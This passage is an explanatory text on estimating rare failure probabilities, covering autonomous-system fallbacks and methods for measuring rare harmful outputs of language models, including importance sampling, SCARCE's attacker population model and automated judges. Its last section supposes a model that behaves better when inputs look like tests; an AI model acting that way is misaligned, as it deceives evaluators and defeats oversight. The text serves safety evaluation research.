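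Many rare kinds of input are harder to deal with than a single kind with the same total frequency. If there are 1,000 kinds, each with a frequency of one in a million, together they make up 0.1% of inputs. After a million inputs, about 37% of the kinds will not have appeared. Even if engineers retrained the component perfectly after each first appearance, the remaining kinds would still make up about 0.037% of inputs.

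The National Academies conclude that some assumptions behind novelty and domain detectors "cannot be checked prior to deployment". Engineers can hold back some known novelties and measure how many a detector finds, but the result predicts the detector's performance in deployment only if future novelties resemble the known ones. They must also assume that the training data vary in every way that matters for recognising new objects. The National Academies also report little guidance in research or standards on evaluating learned components in operation.

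One recommended approach is an "outer loop", in which engineers detect new kinds of input, collect data on them and retrain the system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that the novelty detector and the safety case may also need updating. These changes help the system handle later inputs of the same kind but not the first, so engineers also have to limit the harm the first one can do.

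**Staged release** limits how often a problem can occur before anyone responds. If 1,000 cars each meet 20 pedestrians an hour, a kind of encounter that makes up one in 1,000 will occur about 20 times in the first hour. With ten cars, it will occur about once in five hours, which may leave time to stop the fleet. But ten cars would need about 21 months of continuous driving for a 95% chance of meeting a kind that makes up one in a million. A successful stage is also weak evidence about the next one if the next is in another city.

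Restricting a component's operating domain reduces the number of conditions that engineers have to cover. This works best where they control the surroundings, as in a fenced-off part of a factory. On public roads, new objects can appear even within the permitted conditions, and a self-driving car still has to recognise when it is leaving those conditions.

**A fallback controller** can act even when nobody knows what the new input is. The National Academies suggest slowing down, turning up the headlights, and keeping well away from unfamiliar objects that might move. Suppose one input in 1,000 is of a new kind on which the component always fails. If a detector catches 95% of these inputs and the fallback always works, their contribution to the violation probability falls from 0.001 to 0.00005. Both conditions are hard to meet, because the detector must react in time, which Cao's monitor did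 not always do, and the fallback must be safe in the situation that triggered it. A robot arm can usually lock its joints safely, but a drone cannot simply stop its motors, and a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger.

A fallback is more reliable if it does not depend on a detector to trigger it. For example, a car could always drive slowly enough to stop within the distance its radar has confirmed is clear. The car would not need to recognise what lies ahead, but engineers would still have to verify the radar and the brakes.

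## Language models: estimating the probability of rare harmful outputs

A language model receives new text in almost every query and still has to respond, whereas a car can slow down when it encounters something unfamiliar. The model also answers far more queries than any car has encounters. If it gives a harmful answer to one query in ten million, it will give about 100 harmful answers in a billion queries. Each query is one demand, so the model's probability of failure on demand is 10⁻⁷.

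Plain Monte Carlo is too slow at such rates. By the zero-failure formula, supporting a rate of 10⁻⁷ takes about 30 million queries without a harmful answer. Measuring a rate of 10⁻⁹ to within 10% takes about 10¹¹ queries. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, takes 0.023 seconds to write a short passage. At that speed, writing 10¹¹ passages would take one graphics processor 73 years.

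### Chance in the answer and chance in the prompt

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program usually draws one at random. The same prompt can therefore lead to a harmless answer a million times and a harmful one the next time. Let μ(x) be the probability of a harmful answer to prompt x. If prompts arrive with distribution D, the overall violation probability is

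θ = Σ D(x) μ(x)

Two models can have the same θ and need different tests. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer to each prompt with probability 10⁻⁷, while model B always gives a harmful answer to one in every ten million prompts and never to the rest. Both produce about 100 harmful answers in a billion queries. Sampling many answers to one prompt would reveal model A's rate, but would almost certainly show no failures for model B. Anyone who learns one of model B's bad prompts can trigger the failure every time, while a million attempts on model A have only about a 10% chance of producing any harmful answer.

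### Searching for prompts or extrapolating from activations

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate the probability that a random prompt makes a model output a particular token. The models always output their most probable next token, so the prompt is the only source of randomness. The tokens have no connection to harm, and Wu and Hilton use them as rare events whose true probability they can measure.

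The experiments used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight prompt distributions, such as random English words or pieces of computer code. For each combination of model and distribution, about 4.3 billion prompts were run, and 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ were picked. Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 runs of the model.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, favouring prompts that raise the target token's score. If such a method finds no prompt that produces the target, its estimate is zero.

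Activation extrapolation is meant to avoid this search by using activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. The main version records the activations just before the last step for each of n random prompts. It splits each set into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial sets of activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token.

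Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually large, which happens to each part once in 10,000 prompts. Among 65,536 prompts, about 6.6 have a large first part and 6.6 a large second part. Probably none has both, but about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations of a first part and a second part do, which gives an estimate of 10⁻⁸. This is correct if the two parts are independent, although uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other at unusually large values. If the large values always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁴.

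Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with a loss of p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. Importance sampling had the lower loss of the two approaches overall, and both had a lower loss than plain Monte Carlo. But the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

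Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has the true probabilities in practice. The ranking therefore reflects how much information the estimates contain, and the unadjusted estimates can be much worse. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often returns zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate because the two parts are not fully independent.

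Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero, and a new estimator that applies multilevel splitting to the activations. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, their estimator beat extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, extrapolation could do better because its errors were usually overestimates. A weakness of splitting is that it draws activations from a fitted distribution, which may include combinations that no real prompt produces and omit some that real prompts do.

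### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) examines how risk grows as a model receives more queries. Its method takes the highest probabilities of unwanted behaviour among a sample of prompts and extrapolates from them to a much larger number of queries. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this extrapolation as an extreme-value scaling law, a curve showing how the largest value in a sample grows with sample size.

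As a simplified example, suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the 100th worst has a 10⁻⁷ probability of producing a harmful output, the tenth worst 10⁻⁶ and the worst 10⁻⁵. Each tenfold increase in the sample should then make the worst prompt about ten times as likely to produce one. Among a million prompts, the worst would have a probability of about 1%, which is 1,000 times the highest in the test.

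The result depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If the highest probability grows by a factor of 6 for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it reaches 0.2% at a million prompts. If it grows by a factor of 16, it reaches 4%. The curve must also flatten eventually, because no probability exceeds 1. Engineers can check a forecast by predicting the worst prompt in a larger sample and then testing that sample, but this check supports the curve only up to the size tested. The forecast will not account for a kind of prompt that is absent from the first 1,000 and behaves quite differently.

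The method also needs a clear definition of the behaviour. Yang and colleagues note that Jones and colleagues used the presence of certain keywords as a stand-in for harmful information. Checking for keywords is easy to automate, but a refusal can contain the same words as a harmful answer.

### A modified model as the sampler

Yang and colleagues study the random variation between a language model's answers to one fixed prompt. Their method, iterative unalignment, is a form of importance sampling that draws answers from a modified copy of the model.

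Let p(y) be the probability that the original model writes the answer y, and q(y) the probability that the modified copy does. Both are products of token probabilities, so the weight of an answer with L tokens is also a product:

w(y) = p(y)/q(y) = [p(y₁)/q(y₁)] × [p(y₂ given y₁)/q(y₂ given y₁)] × … , with L factors

Suppose only one three-token answer counts as harmful. The original model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.1, which multiply to 10⁻⁶. The copy gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.1. In 1,000 answers from the copy, about 100 are harmful, each with a weight of 10⁻⁶ / 0.1, or 10⁻⁵. The estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000, or 10⁻⁶, which matches the original model's probability of a harmful answer.

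The training has to make the event more common without changing anything else more than necessary. It repeats four steps:

1. The copy, which starts out identical to the original model, writes 128 answers.
2. The program computes a surrogate, a score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is that a certain word appears, the surrogate is the average log-probability of that word at each position. It gives a useful signal even if the word never appears.
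3. The program also computes a penalty for how far the copy's token probabilities have moved from the original ones.
4. It adjusts the copy's parameters to raise the surrogate minus λ times the penalty.

The program raises λ when a few answers carry most of the total weight and lowers it when the weights are even. After 300 rounds, it stops training and draws new answers for the estimate.

For N answers, the squared relative standard error is

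(1/N) × [(1−r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the share of the copy's answers that show the event, and χ² measures how unevenly the copy has raised the probabilities of such answers. If it has raised them all by the same factor, χ² is zero.

### When the copy misses some harmful answers

The copy under-covers an answer when it produces that answer too rarely relative to the others. Suppose the original model produces two kinds of harmful answer, kind A with probability 10⁻⁸ and kind B with probability 9 × 10⁻⁸, for a total of 10⁻⁷. After training, the copy produces kind A in half of its answers but kind B in only one in a million.

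A test of 128 answers will then contain about 64 of kind A, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the estimate is 10⁻⁸, a tenth of the true value. The weights are perfectly even, so the error cannot be seen in the sample. About one test in 7,800 includes an answer of kind B, whose weight is 0.09, and that test's estimate is about 7,000 times too high. As in the crosswind example, the method is correct on average, but almost every test underestimates the probability.

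Yang and colleagues acknowledge that evenly spread weights in a sample do not prove that the copy covers every harmful answer. The penalty discourages the copy from concentrating on a few answers, but it cannot recover a kind of harmful answer that the surrogate does not reward. They therefore advise choosing a surrogate broader than the event. If the event is that a software agent gains extra permissions and deletes important data, the surrogate could reward any deletion command. Many of the copy's answers would then be harmless attempts, but these only waste samples, whereas a surrogate that is too narrow can make the estimate wrong.

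### Accuracy for each sample

The researchers tested the method mainly on whether a given word or word fragment appears in the answer. To calculate accurate reference values for these events, they had the original model generate about a million ordinary answers. For each answer, they added up the probabilities the model assigned to the word at each position before its first appearance. Each answer then contributes a small positive number instead of a zero or a one. The standard error was below 1% even for a word with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹.

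The table shows how many answers each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference value. Each row gives the geometric mean over ten words with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Gemma-2 is a newer model with 2.6 billion parameters.

| Model and answer length | Plain Monte Carlo | Iterative unalignment, after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 87.3 million | 349 |
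| GPT-2 Small, 30 tokens | 77.3 million | 255 |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 92.4 million | 1,103 |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 135 million | 1,445 |

Training requires a fixed 38,400 additional answers for each word. With training included, the 50-token estimates took about 37 minutes of computing, compared with 25 days for plain Monte Carlo.

The accuracy is still modest. With 128 answers, 95% of estimates for words rarer than 10⁻⁷ fell within a factor of about 15 of the reference value. In five published examples, the copy produced the word in 17% to 62% of its answers. If that share were 30% and all the weights were equal, the standard error would be only 13%, so most of the error must come from uneven weights.

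Other methods did worse on the same kind of event. The cross-entropy method brought no measurable gain for 50-token answers. A random walk through possible answers, which Dorman and colleagues proposed in *Rare event analysis of large language models* (2026), never found the three test words with probabilities below 10⁻⁵. Such walks can pass the usual convergence checks even when they have not found the rare event.

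For events that involve several words, the savings were smaller:

| Event, GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | Probability | Fewer samples by a factor of | Less computing, with training, by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three common words in a set order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 12 | 0.017 |
| Three words in a set order, one of them rarer | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 388 | 1.4 |
| Three words in a set order, one of them much rarer | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,090 | 35 |
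| The same three words in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 196 | 11 |

A factor below 1 means the method used more computation than plain Monte Carlo, about 59 times as much for the most common event. Allowing any order makes the problem harder because the copy has to cover every ordering.

These tests show that the method can work, but it isn't needed for single words. In the 37 minutes that a 50-token estimate took, GPT-2 Small could write about 97,000 ordinary answers. Adding up token probabilities over those answers would give estimates for every word in the vocabulary at once, with a standard error of a few percent. Yang and colleagues chose single-word events because they are easy to check. The method is meant for events where this shortcut isn't available, which are also the hardest events on which to verify its accuracy.

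Yang and colleagues' closest test to harmful content used a simple classifier that rates an answer's profanity from its words. For the strictest threshold, they needed 64 answers from GPT-2 Small instead of about 35,000, and 384 from Gemma-2 instead of about 47,000. These events had probabilities near 10⁻⁴, and the reference values had standard errors of 15% to 18%. They also cite Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), who estimated harmful-output probabilities around 10⁻⁴ with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo. That method needs initial examples of the harmful behaviour.

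A developer would also have to repeat the training for each prompt. At 37 minutes each, 1,000 prompts would take 26 days on one processor. If most of the risk comes from one prompt in a million, those 1,000 will probably not include such a prompt, however accurate each estimate is.

### SCARCE: learning a score for failure

The collision network had a natural score for multilevel splitting, but there is no obvious measure of how close a conversation is to a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues learn a score from embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent text. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they apply their method, SCARCE, to a whole population of users.

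Under the paper's assumptions, a share η of users attack the model and the rest never cause a harmful answer. The tested model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An answer counted as harmful if a second model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, rated it unsafe with a probability above 0.8.

The score comes from the judge's internal representation of the answer, which a small network compresses to 64 numbers. It is the answer's position along the direction in which these numbers vary most. Splitting estimates the probability that the score exceeds a threshold, which is not quite the probability of a harmful answer. The researchers correct for the difference with labelled data:

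P(harmful) = P(high score) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers with a high score. If the probability of a high score is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, with 80% precision and 25% recall, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.8 / 0.25 = 8 × 10⁻⁵.

For values of η from 0.1 down to 0.001, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be much larger. The error also depended heavily on the choice of score. A distance measure that had worked well on images of handwritten digits gave an average error of 57%, and one direction that had also worked on those images gave estimates about 40 times too high.

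The correction did not carry over to a different style of attack. With the old precision and recall, the error was about 42%. Remeasuring both on the new attacks reduced it to 2.9%. A developer would need labelled examples of each new style of attack before trusting the estimate.

The test is also easier than its small probabilities make it seem. Within the attacking group, 5% to 25% of attempts succeeded, and the harmful rate is small only because the researchers multiplied this success rate by η. They obtained the reference values by counting successes and multiplying by η. Plain Monte Carlo on attacks is enough for that, so the experiment does not show that SCARCE has an advantage when attacks themselves almost never succeed.

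Wang and colleagues also use Ville's inequality to prove that, under their assumptions, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate is ever more than 20 times the probability it targets. This gives a lower bound on that probability. For example, an estimate of 10⁻⁶ implies, with 95% confidence, that the probability is at least 5 × 10⁻⁸. A safety claim needs an upper bound, which this result does not provide, although their appendix describes the estimate as a valid one.

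### Users adapt to the model

An estimate of θ applies to one distribution of prompts, and that distribution changes when users share prompts that produce harmful answers. Suppose θ is 10⁻⁷ at launch, and later one query in 100,000 uses a shared prompt that succeeds 10% of the time. A billion queries then produce about 1,000 additional harmful answers, ten times the 100 expected at the launch rate. As with the collision network, a low probability of failure on random inputs gives little protection against someone who chooses the inputs.

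Developers can reply by making the claim conditional. If attackers send a share η of queries and succeed with probability a, while other users trigger harmful answers with probability b, then

θ = ηa + (1−η)b

The developer can track η and a in operation and update the claim as they change. Estimates for a fixed prompt are even more robust because they do not depend on who sends it or how often. If μ(x) is 10⁻⁹, someone who tries that prompt a million times has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful output. However, an attacker can switch to another prompt, and once someone finds a more effective one, a can rise quickly.

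Wu and Hilton also suggest that developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of a harmful output, which generalises the usual practice of retraining on failures that testers have found. With activation extrapolation, developers might make a failure less likely before any tester has triggered it. This would protect against adaptation only if the estimates stayed accurate after training, since a model could learn to lower the estimate without becoming safer.

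### The judge makes more errors than the model

Nobody can read a billion answers, so developers rely on an automated judge. Let s be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The flagged rate is then

θs + (1−θ)f

If the true rate θ is 10⁻⁷ and the false-alarm rate f is one in 1,000, the flagged rate is about 10⁻³, or 10,000 times θ. Subtracting the false alarms is impractical because the developer would need about 400 billion correctly labeled harmless answers to measure f to within half of θ.

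Wang and colleagues found the same problem in their score. At η = 0.001, harmless queries outnumber attacks by about 1,000 to one, so if harmless queries cross the threshold a thousandth as often as attacks do, the estimate doubles.

Importance sampling leaves the judge's false positives in the sample. If the event is "the judge flags the answer", a good sampler draws flagged answers in the same proportions as the model produces them, so only one in 10,000 is truly harmful. A person who checked 300 of them would probably find no harmful ones.

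But false alarms only raise the flagged rate, so they do not invalidate an upper bound. The true rate θ cannot exceed the flagged rate divided by s. If the judge catches 80% of harmful answers and flags one answer in a million, θ is at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. A bound this low requires a judge with very few false alarms and a reliable value for s. Requiring two judges to agree could reduce false alarms, but it also lowers s, and the judges' errors may coincide on difficult answers, as errors did in separately written programs.

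Developers can sometimes evaluate software agents without a judge, because an ordinary program can check records to see whether an agent deleted a file or made a payment. Estimates near 10⁻⁷ are most credible for events of this kind. Dangerous help in an explanation is much harder to define, and human experts may disagree about whether it is present in more than one case in ten million.

### The model may respond differently to a test

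Test prompts can differ from real ones in ways that a language model detects, such as invented names or unusually tidy files. Training could lead the model to behave better when it detects these signs. Suppose it takes a harmful action with probability 10⁻⁴ on real inputs and 10⁻⁹ on inputs that look like tests. A perfect estimator applied to the test prompts would return 10⁻⁹, which is 100,000 times lower than the probability in actual use.

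Iterative unalignment does not avoid this error. The modified copy may readily take the harmful action, but the importance weights convert its results back to the original model's probability on the same prompt, which is 10⁻⁹ if the prompt looks like a test.

The best way to keep a model from behaving differently in tests is to test it on real inputs. A model's output probabilities depend only on its parameters, its settings and the text it receives. So if a developer replays a logged conversation exactly, up to the point where the model replies, the input contains no sign of a test, and the model's probabilities are the same as they were in use. A random sample of such logs also reflects the operational profile at the time of logging. The developer can then apply any of the estimators for a fixed prompt without establishing whether the model can recognise tests.

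Replay works less well for agents because their actions affect what they read next. Once an agent runs a command that is not in the log, the developer has to supply a result, usually from a simulated computer. Any way the simulation differs from the real system could reveal to the agent that it is being tested, and the most harmful actions often come after many simulated steps. Using a copy of the real system reduces these differences, but the developer still has to assume that the agent cannot detect the remaining ones.
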